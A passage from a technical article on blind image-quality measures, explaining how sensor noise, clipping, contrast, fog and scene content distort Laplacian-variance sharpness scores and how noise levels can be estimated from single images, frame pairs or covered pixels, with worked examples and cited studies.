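Other measures use an image's spatial frequencies. Power usually falls from low frequencies (coarse detail) to high ones (fine detail), and blur makes this fall steeper. *High Frequency Content based Stimulus for Perceptual Sharpness Assessment in Natural Images* (Saha and Wu, 2014) describes a method by Vu and colleagues that combines the slope of this fall with a measure of contrast called total variation, the sum of the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. The method needs a Fourier transform for each block of the image, which is slower than applying a small kernel.

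Saha and Wu's method filters out everything except fine detail, gives more weight to areas with strong local contrast, and builds a map of sharpness, whose maximum is the score. They tested it on four collections of photographs rated for quality by people, who may well forgive a blurred background if the subject is sharp. Taking the maximum is risky when monitoring a camera, because if grease smears the left half of the lens, the clean right half can still produce a high score.

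An image can be broken down into striped patterns from coarse to fine, and phase describes where the crests of each pattern lie. At a sharp edge, the crests of coarse and fine patterns line up, and blur disturbs this alignment. The LPC-SI method checks the alignment at each location with filters of several sizes and directions, which makes it one of the slower classical measures. The Sharpness Index, which *Blind Motion Deblurring with Pixel-Wise Kernel Estimation via Kernel Prediction Networks* uses, scrambles the phases by convolving the image with white noise. This breaks edges up into texture and raises the total variation. The larger the rise relative to what chance would produce, the sharper the original image. White noise already has random phases, so adding it to an image should lower the score.

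Metric Q uses direction for a similar purpose. *A Dictionary Based Approach for Removing Out-of-Focus Blur* (2024) divides the image into patches and calculates two numbers for each, $s_1$ and $s_2$, which give the strength of the brightness changes along the strongest direction and at right angles to it. The score for a patch is

$$Q_k = s_1 \, \frac{s_1 - s_2}{s_1 + s_2}$$

The total includes only patches with a clear direction. At an edge, almost all the changes point the same way, so $s_1$ is much larger than $s_2$. Blur lowers $s_1$. Noise adds changes in every direction, which brings the two numbers closer together. For example, if $s_1 = 10$ and $s_2 = 1$, the score is 8.2. Noise that adds 24 to the square of each number gives $s_1 = 11.1$ and $s_2 = 5$, and the score falls to 4.2. Metric Q has no upper limit, so a single value is hard to interpret without others for comparison.

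### The threshold of 100

A common rule treats an image as blurred when the variance of its Laplacian is below 100. *Impact of Automatic Image Classification and Blind Deconvolution in Improving Text Detection* (Albarillo and Fernandez, 2022) used this rule to decide which of 233 photographs of signs and other lettering to deblur before running CRAFT, a program that finds text. The two photographs shown as blurred examples scored 7.97 and 28.99, and the two shown as clear examples scored 265.99 and 693.66.

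CRAFT alone scored 91.42% on a combined measure of precision and recall. Deblurring every photograph raised the score to 93.37% at best, while deblurring only the 63 photographs below the threshold raised it to 94.47%. The threshold helped by excluding some photographs on which deblurring would have worsened the results. Even among the 63, deblurring improved the results on only 13 and worsened them on 7.

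Albarillo and Fernandez tried thresholds of 30, 50, 80, 100, 150 and 200 and kept 100 because it gave the best result, apparently on the same photographs they used to report the improvement. They also had no separate labels showing which photographs were blurred. So 100 was a good threshold for deblurring with this program and this collection, but there is little reason to expect it to suit a car camera. In the earlier example, a threshold of 100 separates the sharp edge, at 162, from the blurred one, at 18. But an image with ten such blurred edges would score 180 and pass as sharp.

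### How noise raises the score

Noise can also lift a blurred image over the threshold. Suppose the sensor adds white noise with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel. The Laplacian adds the noise values of the four neighbours and subtracts four times the noise value of the centre pixel. For independent values, the variance of such a sum is $s^2$ times the sum of the squared weights:

$$(1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 4^2)\, s^2 = 20 s^2$$

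The noise is also independent of the scene, so this amount adds to the scene's variance. A featureless image therefore scores $20s^2$, which reaches 100 when $s = \sqrt{100/20} = 2.24$ grey levels. At that noise level, which is less than 1% of the range from 0 to 255, the rule would classify the image as sharp.

The earlier notation shows why blur does not protect against this. With $L(f)$ for the Laplacian's factor at each frequency, the score is

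$$V = \int |L(f)|^2 \big( |H(f)|^2 S(f) + N(f) \big)\, df$$

where the integral covers stripes in every direction. Lens blur lowers only the scene's term, $|H(f)|^2 S(f)$, so as the lens drifts out of focus, the score falls towards $20s^2$ rather than zero.

Shot noise raises the sharpness score more in low light. Suppose a camera adjusts image brightness so that a plain grey wall always has the value 100. In good light, at 10,000 photons per pixel, shot noise is one grey level and adds 20 to the score. At night, at 100 photons per pixel, it is ten grey levels and adds 2,000. The score rises even though the wall has no detail and the lens hasn't changed.

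In the formula, $s$ is the noise in the grey image. The usual conversion from colour averages the three components, which reduces independent noise in them by about a third. The mildest noise in Dodge and Karam's experiment has a standard deviation of 10 in each colour component, or about 6.7 in grey. It adds roughly 890 to the score, more than the total score of the clearest example from Albarillo and Fernandez.

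Smoothing the image slightly before applying the Laplacian reduces the effect of noise. A 3×3 average with weights of 4 in the centre, 2 at the sides and 1 at the corners, all divided by 16, lowers the noise contribution from $20s^2$ to $0.41s^2$. Smoothing also narrows the gap between sharp and blurred edges. The sharp example edge scores nine times as high as the blurred one without smoothing, but only three times as high with it.

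The table shows how much noise it takes for the blurred example to match the score of the sharp, noise-free one.

| Measure | Sharp edge | Blurred edge | Added by noise | Noise needed to match, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the Laplacian | 162 | 18 | $20s^2$ | 2.7 |
| The same after light smoothing | 20.3 | 6.8 | $0.41s^2$ | 5.8 |
| Tenengrad, average per pixel | 2,592 | 1,440 | $24s^2$ | 6.9 |

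Tenengrad adds slightly more noise variance than the Laplacian, but it scores edges much higher, so the same noise matters less. The exact limits depend on the number and strength of edges in the image.

Noise also makes the score vary at random from one frame to the next. *root mean square error in passive autofocusing* derives the resulting autofocus error, and its predictions agreed with experiments. The random variation shrinks as the score covers more pixels, so it is small for a full frame, but the added $20s^2$ does not depend on image size.

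### Comparisons under noise

*Analysis of focus measure operators for shape-from-focus* (Pertuz, Puig and Garcia, 2013) compares a wide range of focus measures at different levels of noise, contrast and saturation, and with different window sizes. The measures are used to recover depth. A camera photographs a scene at many focus settings, and software finds the setting at which each pixel is sharpest. Each setting corresponds to a distance, so if noise changes which setting measures as sharpest, the depth estimate is wrong.

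For the simulated scenes, Pertuz and colleagues placed textures on surfaces 7.5 to 12.5 centimetres from the lens and moved the focus from 5 to 20 centimetres. For the real scenes, they placed objects at known distances from a webcam and a Sony camera. On their companion page, *focus measure*, they sort the measures into six families and warn that the Laplacian is more sensitive to noise than the gradient and that most measures need a scene with plenty of texture.

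In a later test on the same kind of task, *Robust Shape from Focus via Multiscale Directional Dilated Laplacian and Recurrent Network* (2025) added Gaussian noise with a variance of only 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of 2.55 on the 255-level scale, close to the 2.24 derived above. At the two pixels examined in one scene, the standard 3×3 Laplacian peaked further from the true focus than four versions that compare pixels over longer distances. Two pixels are only an illustration, but the result fits the theory, because wider comparisons give less weight to the finest detail.

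Microscopy studies mostly agree that the measures that find focus most accurately cope poorly with noise. In a comparison of 16 measures described in *A Method for Medical Microscopic Images’ Sharpness Evaluation*, Tenengrad was the best at finding focus but was weak under noise. *Robust Automatic Focus Algorithm for Low Contrast Images* cites an earlier comparison in which Tenengrad, a similar gradient measure and the Laplacian were the most accurate but were very sensitive to noise and unreliable in low light. *An Open-Source Framework for Automated High-Throughput Cell Biology Experiments* tested Tenengrad and three Laplacian measures and found Tenengrad the most robust. By contrast, *An enhanced mountain climbing search algorithm to enable fast and accurate autofocusing* cites a study at 50-fold magnification in which a Laplacian measure was more stable under noise than two simple gradient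 measures. Neither of those was Tenengrad, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

The clearest numbers come from medical imaging. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation* (Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues, 2024) used one slice from each of 100 magnetic resonance scans of brains with tumours. The researchers applied 11 distortions separately, each at five strengths, from barely visible to bad enough to prevent a diagnosis. The table compares the median scores under blur and noise with those after a plain shift in brightness, which the study's rescaling of pixel values cancels out.

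| Measure | Under Gaussian blur | Under Gaussian noise | Effect of noise on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the Laplacian | × 0.08 | × 4.4 | much sharper |
| Blur effect (re-blurring) | × 1.24 | × 0.64 | sharper |
| Edge width | × 1.59 | × 0.92 | slightly sharper |
| Just-noticeable blur | × 3.1 | × 0.51 | sharper |
| CPBD | × 0.47 | × 1.27 | sharper |

In this study, the blur effect, edge width and just-noticeable blur scores rise with blur, while the other two fall. All five responded correctly to blur alone, but noisy images scored as sharper than clean ones on every measure. Edge width changed least under noise, by 8%.

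These scans probably exaggerate the effect of noise, because the area around the brain is completely black and noise adds variation where there was none, whereas an image of a busy street already has a lot of real detail. But Dohmen and colleagues never combined blur with noise, which is the case that matters most for a camera at night. Blur lowered the variance of the Laplacian by a factor of 12 and noise raised it by a factor of more than 4, so an image with both could easily have a normal score.

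Combining several measures still takes little computation, but it may not solve the problem. In *Video Deblurring by Sharpness Prior Detection and Edge Information*, Tian, Brau and colleagues (2025) fed six focus measures, including a gradient, a Laplacian and a wavelet measure, into a logistic regression. This is a simple formula that weighs the measures and classifies each frame as sharp or blurred. This method took 5.71 seconds per video on average, compared with 46 seconds for a neural network.

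On one dataset, the regression was right for 95.85% of frames and the network for 98.41%. On another, where about half the frames were sharp and the amount of blur varied more, the regression was right for 75.95%. The network was right for 60.39% there, but it had been trained on the first dataset. Tian and colleagues had created the blur by averaging up to 15 consecutive frames from a fast camera. Averaging also reduces noise, so the blurred frames were probably less noisy than the sharp ones. If so, the measures' response to noise would have made blur easier to detect here, but it would make blur harder to detect on a real camera in poor light.

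### When the scores follow blur

All of these measures are most reliable when the scene stays the same. *Discovery of spontaneous mesoscopic strain waves in nematic domains* (2025), an X-ray microscopy study, uses the Laplacian this way. It smooths each image to reduce noise, computes the variance and maximum of the Laplacian, and rescales both to their ranges within one dataset. It then picks the image with the highest combined score. Because the method only ranks images from the same dataset, it doesn't need a threshold such as 100.

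The exposure has to stay the same too. Doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles every difference between neighbours, which quadruples the variance of the Laplacian with no change in focus. In Dohmen and colleagues' experiment, a change in the tone curve that darkened the mid-greys cut the variance by more than half, while edge width changed by only 5%. Edge width and re-blurring are therefore safer when the light varies, although a longer exposure can still add real motion blur.

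A security camera fixed on a warehouse door comes close to meeting these conditions. If its operator compares frames taken at noon each day, with the door closed and the camera settings locked, a steady fall in the score is good evidence that the lens is getting dirty or drifting out of focus. A camera on a moving car records a different scene in every frame, so a single low score is much weaker evidence of a lens problem.

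Noise has to be low compared with the change the operator wants to detect. In the example with one edge, blur lowers the variance of the Laplacian by 144. Noise of half a grey level adds 5, which hardly matters, but noise of three grey levels adds 180 and hides the blur. An operator who knows the noise level can subtract its contribution. The blurred, noisy image then scores 198 − 180 = 18, the correct value. But the estimate of the noise level has to be accurate. An estimate of 2.7 grey levels instead of 3 leaves a score of 52, and an estimate of 3.3 gives −20, which is impossible for a variance.

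## Measuring noise without a reference

The correction for noise in a sharpness score goes wrong if the noise estimate is off by even 0.3 grey levels, and that accuracy is hard to reach from a single image. Neighbouring pixels differ a lot on a gravel road because of its texture, but they also differ on a smooth wall in poor light because of noise. The variance of a small area is the scene's variance plus the noise variance, and the two can't be separated from the total alone.

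Methods that measure noise without a reference separate it from scene detail by assuming that noise is present everywhere and has no preferred direction, while scenes have some plain areas and much of their detail lies along edges. When a scene breaks these assumptions, the estimate is wrong. For example, the methods often mistake fine texture such as gravel for noise.

### Immerkaer's mask

In 1996, John Immerkaer published a method that needs only one pass over the image. It applies this kernel at each pixel:

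$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 4 & -2 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

*Noise estimation in remote sensing imagery using data masking* (Corner, Narayanan and Reichenbach, 2003) describes the noise-estimation filter as a difference of two Laplacians. This is equivalent to taking the second difference across the image and then down it. The filter gives zero where brightness is constant or changes at a steady rate. Unlike the Laplacian, it also gives zero on perfectly vertical or horizontal edges, where brightness changes in only one direction. It still responds to diagonal edges and corners.

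So does noise. White noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ produces responses with variance

$$(4 \times 1^2 + 4 \times 2^2 + 4^2)\,\sigma^2 = 36\sigma^2$$

and therefore a standard deviation of $6\sigma$. For Gaussian noise, the average absolute response is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times that. Undoing both factors gives the formula in *Note on Implementation of “Fast Noise Variance Estimation” by J. Immerkær* (2019):

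$$\hat\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{\pi/2}}{6\,(W-2)(H-2)} \sum |I * M|$$

Here $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the image $I$. The formula subtracts 2 from each because the kernel doesn't fit on the outermost rows and columns.

Here are two invented frames of the same 16 pixels. The true brightness is 50 on the left and 140 on the right. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.22 in frame A and 1.12 in frame B.

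$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 51 & 50 & 138 & 141 \\ 52 & 49 & 140 & 139 \\ 50 & 51 & 141 & 138 \\ 49 & 52 & 140 & 139 \end{bmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 49 & 51 & 140 & 140 \\ 50 & 51 & 139 & 140 \\ 51 & 49 & 142 & 138 \\ 51 & 50 & 138 & 141 \end{bmatrix}$$

The ordinary standard deviation of the values in A is 44.5, nearly all of it due to the edge. The kernel fits at four positions in A, where its responses are −10, 6, 1 and 5. Their absolute values add up to 22, so the estimate is $1.253 \times 22 / 24 = 1.15$, close to the true 1.22.

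### The wavelet median rule

A wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse version and several sets of detail. The set called HH holds the finest diagonal detail. With the simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, each 2×2 block with $a$ and $b$ in its top row and $c$ and $d$ below gives one coefficient, $(a - b - c + d)/2$. Dividing by 2 keeps the noise at its original standard deviation. Half of all Gaussian values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of zero, so

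$$\hat\sigma = \frac{\operatorname{median}|HH|}{0.6745}$$

The four blocks of frame A give coefficients of −1, −2, 1 and 1. Their median absolute value is 1, so the noise estimate is 1.48. This is less accurate than the mask's estimate of 1.15, but with only four coefficients the difference is mostly due to chance.

A few strong details hardly affect the median. If a bright speck changed the −2 to −40, the average absolute value would jump from 1.25 to 10.75, while the median would stay at 1. The rule therefore works well on images with corners and diagonal edges, as long as these occupy a small part of the image.

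### The smallest eigenvalue

Another family of methods cuts the image into small overlapping patches and looks for patterns along which the scene doesn't vary. For example, suppose each patch is two neighbouring pixels, the scene is so smooth that the two are always equal, and each pixel's brightness has a variance of 100 across patches. The covariance matrix, which records how the pixels vary together, then has eigenvalues of 200, the variance along the pattern "both brighter or both darker", and 0, the variance along "one brighter, the other darker". White noise with variance 4 adds 4 to each, making them 204 and 4, so the smaller eigenvalue equals the noise variance.

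*An Image Noise Level Estimation Based on Tensor T-Product* (2025) uses the same relation for larger patches:

$$\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_y) = \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_x) + \sigma^2$$

where $\Sigma_y$ and $\Sigma_x$ are the covariance matrices of the noisy and noise-free patches. To make $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_x)$ zero, the method keeps only patches with weak texture, which it recognises by a largest eigenvalue below a threshold.

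With a limited number of patches, the eigenvalues that contain only noise scatter around $\sigma^2$, and the smallest of them tends to lie below it. Chen, Zhu and Heng analysed this relationship in *An Efficient Statistical Method for Image Noise Level Estimation* (2015) and concluded that many leading methods of the time underestimated noise. Their correction, which *Control Architecture and Design for a Multi-robotic Visual Servoing System* (2025) adopts for camera-guided robots, compares the mean of the eigenvalues with their median. Scene detail produces a few very large eigenvalues, which pull the mean above the median. The correction discards the largest eigenvalues until the mean and median match, then uses the mean of the rest to estimate $\sigma^2$. Suppose the eigenvalues are 200, 30, 4.4, 4.2, 4.0, 3.8 and 3.6. Taking the square root of the smallest gives a noise level of 1.90.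 After 200 and 30 are discarded, the mean and median are both 4.0, which gives a noise level of 2.00.

### Accuracy at low and high noise

Corner and colleagues tested a method built on Immerkaer's mask. It removes the edges that survive the mask, measures the standard deviation in each 9×9 block and takes the median of these values. They added Gaussian noise to simple test patterns and to satellite images, rounded the results to whole numbers and averaged 20 runs. The table shows some of their estimates, in grey levels.

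| True noise | Plain grey image | Farmland by a river | Rugged, forested hills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.26 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| 1.73 | 1.57 | 1.84 | 1.66 |
| 3.16 | 2.51 | 2.64 | 2.77 |

At the lowest noise level, the estimate for the hills is 78% too high. Part of this error comes from the terrain, and part may come from the satellite sensor's own noise, which Corner and colleagues counted as part of the scene. At the highest level, all three estimates are 12% to 21% too low. Corner and colleagues attribute this to the small blocks, and with 25×25 blocks the estimate for the plain image rose from 2.51 to 2.99. However, larger blocks increased the errors at low noise in the satellite image they tried.

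All three errors in the bottom row exceed 0.3 grey levels, so none of these estimates would be accurate enough to correct the Laplacian score in the earlier example. Noise of 3.16 is still mild compared with the noise in Dodge and Karam's tests.

Maier (2013), whose software applies Immerkaer's original method to medical scans, warns of the opposite error, that the estimate tends to be too low when there is little noise. Both findings may be right, because medical scans often have a large black background, where rounding and clipping can remove weak noise altogether.

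Noise estimates can depend heavily on which part of the image is measured. Raghavan, Rao and Selvi (2026), in *AVID*, applied Immerkaer's method to 200 frames each from a colour and an infrared camera used to watch for drones. The median estimate for whole frames was 0.302 grey levels in colour and 0.638 in infrared. In the top third of the frame, which is often plain sky, the medians were 0.027 and 0.047, less than a tenth as large. Nobody had measured the true noise, so these results don't test the method's accuracy. The sky figures are also far below the 0.29 grey levels that rounding alone adds when values vary freely. Rounding or earlier processing had probably made neighbouring pixels identical in much of the sky, so the low figures are a poor measure of the sensor's noise.

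### Noise that grows with brightness

A single value of $\sigma$ is a poor description of a real sensor, because shot noise is stronger in bright areas. Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018), in *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, describe the standard model, in which the noise variance is a straight line:

$$\operatorname{var} = a\,y + b$$

where $y$ is the noise-free brightness. The slope $a$ represents shot noise, and $b$ represents noise that is present even in the dark, such as heat and readout noise.

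Foi and colleagues' 2008 method fits the line from one raw image (the sensor's values before any processing). It filters the image, groups pixels of similar brightness, and measures each group's mean and variance, which give one point on a graph of variance against brightness. It then finds the line's parameters, $a$ and $b$, that make the whole set of points most likely.

Azzari and colleagues checked such a fit by photographing two bananas on a dark background 30 times with a Samsung phone sensor, keeping the scene and settings fixed, and measuring how much the pixels varied between frames. From a single frame, their software estimated $a = 0.004315$ and $b = 0.00005814$, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column below applies these two estimates.

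| Average brightness | Variance measured from the 30 frames | Variance predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.0002 | 0.00017 |
| 0.3 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| 0.7 | 0.0029 | 0.0031 |
| 0.95 | 0.0024 | 0.0042 |

The first three rows agree well, but the last doesn't because the brightest pixels had reached the top of the sensor's range. The table covers only one sensor and one scene, which had plenty of plain areas in both dark and light tones.

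*YOND* (2025), a method for removing noise from raw images, requires flat areas that contain enough pixels and cover a wide range of brightness. Images without such areas make the fit harder. If all the flat areas are mid-grey, a steep line with a small $b$ fits as well as a level line with a large $b$. To reduce the effect of remaining detail, *YOND* makes a first estimate, uses it to denoise the image, and subtracts the variance of the denoised image from that of the noisy one before fitting again.

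The line may also differ between colours. *RPG-VST* (2026) fits $a$ and $b$ separately to the red, blue and two green sets of pixels in a raw image, and derives how a wrong fit leaves errors that change with brightness. *Analysis and Extension of the PCA Method* (Colom and Buades, 2016) extends the eigenvalue approach to estimate a noise curve. All these fits work best on raw data. *Practical Noise Simulation for RGB Images* (2022) points out that the values of $a$ and $b$ for a raw image no longer hold after it is converted to an ordinary colour image.

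The two numbers can be looked up in the camera's files, but they aren't always reliable. *SNIC* (2025) tested the noise profiles supplied by camera makers or Adobe against its own calibration. It ran a denoising network on real noise and on noise simulated from each source. If the simulation is realistic, the network should score about the same on both. For an iPhone's main camera, the scores differed by 5.33 decibels with the supplied profile and 1.89 with the calibration.

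### A second frame and covered pixels

A running camera can avoid the problem of texture by comparing two frames of a static scene. The scene is the same in both, so subtracting one frame from the other cancels it and leaves only the difference of two independent noise values. The variance of that difference is $2\sigma^2$, so

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{var}(y_1 - y_2)$$

In the example, the 16 differences between A and B average zero and their squares add up to 42. Their variance is $42/16 = 2.625$. Half of that is 1.31, and its square root, 1.15, is the noise estimate. The edge doesn't affect the estimate, and a texture such as gravel wouldn't either. Sorting the pixels into groups by brightness before taking the variances gives the points for fitting $a$ and $b$.

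The scene has to be very still. If vibration shifts a sharp edge with a contrast of 90 grey levels by a tenth of a pixel, the pixel on the edge changes by 9 levels, far more than the noise in this example. In a car, the estimate would have to be made while the car is stopped, and would still have to exclude moving people and trees. If most of the view is still, computing the variance in small blocks and taking the median reduces the effect of movement. Flickering lamps also add to the difference between frames. Any fixed pattern cancels along with the scene, so the estimate misses faults such as a permanently bright column.

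Many sensors also have some pixels under an opaque cover. These receive no light, so their variance gives $b$ whatever the camera is pointing at. A rise in $b$ suggests that the sensor is hot or its electronics are failing. Covered pixels can't measure shot noise, so the operator needs to know $a$ from an earlier calibration. *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021) describes such a calibration for three phone cameras. Dark frames at each sensitivity setting give $b$, and evenly lit frames at several light levels give $a$ as the slope of variance against mean. The monitor can then predict a pixel's noise from its brightness and the camera's settings, without assuming anything about texture. But it needs access to raw data, and the calibration can't reveal later changes in the sensor's response to light.

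### Clipping in black and white areas

A sensor clips values outside its range, recording them as the lowest or highest value it can. On a truly black surface, noise would make about half of the values negative, and the camera records all of those as zero. By the formulas of Azzari and colleagues, the standard deviation of the recorded values is then 58% of the true noise level. It is 87% where the true brightness lies one standard deviation inside the range, and 8% where it lies two standard deviations outside, as in an overexposed sky.

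This explains the last row of the Samsung table. At a brightness of 0.95, the line predicts a standard deviation of 0.064, but the recorded values' standard deviation is 0.049, about a quarter less. The same effect applies to every estimator in this section, including the difference between two frames. The wavelet rule's estimate drops to zero once more than half of the 2×2 blocks are completely black or completely white, which can easily happen at night.

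Clipping also shifts the average. On a truly black surface, the recorded mean is 0.4 standard deviations too high, so averaging many frames doesn't recover the correct value. *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms* (2017) criticises earlier studies for ignoring this when they averaged frames to make a clean reference.

The method of Foi and colleagues models clipping and estimates the noise as it was before the values were cut off. A simpler monitor can leave out dark and bright areas whose averages are within two or three standard deviations of the clipping limits. It has to leave out whole areas because removing only the clipped pixels would still cut off one side of the noise distribution.

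### Low noise from a blocked lens

Even a correct noise estimate doesn't measure how much of the scene the camera has recorded. If mud covers the Samsung sensor's lens and the average brightness falls from 0.5 to 0.025 with the settings unchanged, the fitted line predicts that the standard deviation of the noise will fall from 0.047 to 0.013. A rule that treats low noise as good quality would rate the blocked camera as much better than the clean one. If the camera then raises its sensitivity, the noise may rise again, so the direction of the change isn't a reliable sign of blockage. A frozen camera that keeps sending the same frame has a frame difference of exactly zero.

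A monitor therefore has to compare the noise with the total variation in the image, for example by subtracting the noise's share, $20\hat\sigma^2$, from the variance of the Laplacian. The result is close to zero for an evenly blocked lens at any noise level, but it is also close to zero when a clean camera faces a blank wall. The noise estimate should come from frame differences or calibration where possible, because an estimate from a single image can include texture such as gravel, and subtracting it would then remove real detail.

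## How scene content misleads the measures

Even with a perfect correction for noise, a sharpness score depends on the scene. The lens's blur and the scene's detail enter the score only as a product, $|H(f)|^2 S(f)$. A low score can therefore come from a badly focused lens or from a scene with little fine detail, and a single image isn't enough to tell which.

A simple case makes the mixture visible. Suppose an image $W$ pixels wide contains $n$ edges running from top to bottom, each with a contrast of $C$ grey levels, and the lens spreads each edge into a ramp $b$ pixels long. The Laplacian is $C/b$ at one end of each ramp, $-C/b$ at the other and zero everywhere else, as long as the ramps don't touch. The variance is then

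$$V = \frac{2nC^2}{W b^2}$$

Doubling the blur width divides the score by four, as does halving the contrast or removing three-quarters of the edges.

### Contrast

The effect of contrast holds for any image, not just for neat vertical edges. Suppose flatter light moves every pixel $I$ closer to the mean brightness $m$ by a factor $c$, so that the new image is $I' = m + c(I - m)$. The weights in the Laplacian kernel add up to zero, so the constant parts cancel and each response simply shrinks by $c$:

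$$\nabla^2 I' = c\,\nabla^2 I \quad\Rightarrow\quad V' = c^2 V$$

With $c = 1/2$, a sharp image that scored 240 falls to 60, and a threshold of 100 labels it blurred although nobody has touched the lens. It would cross the threshold at $c = \sqrt{100/240} = 0.65$, so losing 35% of the contrast is enough. (Sensor noise doesn't shrink with the scene's contrast, so a noisy image loses a little less.)

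The formula for edges gives the following scores for four invented scenes, all 100 pixels wide and free of noise.

| Scene | Edges | Contrast | Blur width, pixels | Score | Result at a threshold of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brick wall in sunlight | 30 | 20 | 1 (sharp) | 240 | sharp |
| The same wall in flat light | 30 | 10 | 1 (sharp) | 60 | blurred |
| Plastered wall with one corner | 1 | 40 | 1 (sharp) | 32 | blurred |
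| Large black lettering on white | 10 | 200 | 8 | 125 | sharp |

The rule gets three of the four wrong.

### Plain scenes and busy ones

The usual false alarm is a sharp image of a plain surface, such as a plastered wall. Albarillo and Fernandez note that a very low variance means the image has very few edges, which is true of both a blurred street and a clear sky.

Scores for night roads are harder to predict. If headlamps light a tenth of the frame, and that tenth would score 240 by itself, the black area lowers the whole frame's score to 24. Noise with a standard deviation of two grey levels would then add 80, bringing the total to 104. The frame would pass, even though noise contributes more than three-quarters of its score.

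Foliage, gravel and text cause the opposite error, in which a blurred image passes. The lettering in the table would score 8,000 in focus, so it can lose more than 98% of its score and still pass. Its strokes are ten pixels wide, so it stays readable under a blur of eight pixels, but smaller print on the same sign, with strokes two or three pixels wide, would be unreadable.

### Depth of field and fog

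A lens with a shallow depth of field keeps only a narrow range of distances in focus. If a face fills a tenth of a portrait and would have a sharpness score of 800 by itself, a smooth, blurred background lowers the score for the whole picture to about 80. If the camera mistakenly focuses on a hedge behind the face, the score may well rise even though the face is blurred.

Photographers often blur backgrounds on purpose. In *GBSD*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built an image generator that produces such blur on request, for example a sharp pile of carrots with a soft-focus rabbit on top. They measure the results with the variance of the Laplacian, counting a lower score as better for background blur and a higher one as better for detail. Their pictures are supposed to have both, so one score for the whole frame can't show whether the generator has succeeded.

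Fog replaces part of the light from an object with grey light. If a fraction $t$ of the object's light gets through, the contrast falls by the factor $t$ and the score by $t^2$. If 65% gets through 50 metres of fog, a view that would score 240 in clear air scores 101 at 50 metres and 43 at 100 metres, assuming the image contains the same detail at both distances.

Here the low score is partly correct. The signal shrinks while the sensor noise stays the same, so the image does hold less information about the road, although cleaning the lens won't fix that.

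### Texture counted as noise

Scene texture can also inflate noise estimates. Suppose the brightness of a gravel road varies randomly from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 3 grey levels, and the sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 grey level. The variances add to 10, so a single-image estimate gives a noise level of 3.16, more than three times the true value. A random texture of only about one grey level would be enough to explain the overestimate for the forested hills in the satellite test by Corner and colleagues.

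The error also affects the sharpness score. The gravel's variance of the Laplacian is $20 \times 10 = 200$, but noise contributes only 20 of that. Subtracting the estimated noise contribution removes all 200, so a sharp image of gravel gets the same corrected score as a blank wall.

### The Sun as a nearly constant scene

The variance of the Laplacian works much better when the scene hardly changes. The Sun is such a scene, because in white light it is a bright disc with a crisp outline and almost no features. *Solar image quality assessment* (So, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) used the measure to track how the atmosphere blurred images from a small telescope on the roof of the Hong Kong Space Museum. Sunspots add edges, but the paper reports that they typically make no systematic difference to the score.

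The raw scores varied from day to day, perhaps because of the weather or because the operator focused the telescope slightly differently. To remove these differences, So and colleagues subtracted each day's median score from the scores of that day's images. The adjusted scores were low in the morning, highest around noon and lowest near sunset. They rose with the Sun's height above the horizon and levelled off at about 40 degrees. This is expected because light from a low Sun passes through more air.

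The trend was weak for single images and became clear only in the medians of all the images within each narrow range of solar height. Two curves modelled on standard formulas for the amount of air along the line of sight fitted these medians closely, with $R^2$ values of 0.962 and 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Even for this scene, So and colleagues discarded most of their images. Clouds change the content, so they dropped images that were at least 80% black and days with too little sunshine. They kept 65,172 of 288,756 images, taken on 168 days. They also compared the scores with formulas for the air path, not with a separate measurement of blur. A low Sun is dimmer as well as blurrier, and unless the exposure compensates, the dimming alone lowers the score through the contrast effect, which may account for some of the trend.

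### Microscope slides

Pathology laboratories scan thin slices of stained tissue, and the scanners sometimes leave part of a slide out of focus. Lighting and magnification are well controlled, so apart from focus, the images differ mainly in the tissue they show. *Focus Quality Assessment of High-Throughput Whole Slide Imaging in Digital Pathology* (Hosseini, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) states that sharpness measures are highly effective for comparing images of the same tissue at different focus depths, but that scoring patches from all over a slide is much harder because the tissue varies so much.

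Researchers tested 11 measures on 864 patches whose true distance from best focus was known. The rank correlation between score and distance ranged from 0.30 to 0.86. Their own measure, FQPath, had the highest correlation, but they had tuned its settings on patches from the same collection.

Wang, Hosseini and colleagues (2020), in *FocusLiteNN*, then used FocusPath, a larger version of that collection, and TCGA@Focus, which has 14,371 patches from 1,000 slides and 52 organ types. The table gives the AUC for telling sharp patches from blurred ones.

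| Measure | FocusPath, nine slides | TCGA@Focus, 52 organ types |
|---|---|---|
| Global phase coherence | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Local phase coherence | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| FQPath | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Maximum local variation | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| FocusLiteNN, one learned filter | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, a deep network | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Global phase coherence separated sharp patches from blurred ones well on FocusPath, but did slightly worse than chance on TCGA@Focus. One likely reason is that FocusPath shows each piece of tissue at 16 focus depths, so the sharp and blurred groups contain the same tissue, and content can scatter the scores but can't favour one group. In TCGA@Focus, the sharp and blurred patches come from different places on the slides. The slides also differ in staining and scanner, so the drop can't be attributed to tissue type alone.

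The learned filter performed surprisingly well with only 148 parameters. It passes a 7×7 kernel over each colour channel and combines the largest and smallest responses. Using the extremes instead of an average probably makes the score depend less on how many edges a patch contains. Training on nine stains may also have helped.

The published figures for the older measures warrant some caution. The rank correlation between maximum local variation and focus distance was 0.33 in the 2018 test and 0.86 in the 2020 test, on two versions of the same collection. A gap this large suggests the software settings or the choice of patches matters as much as the measure itself.

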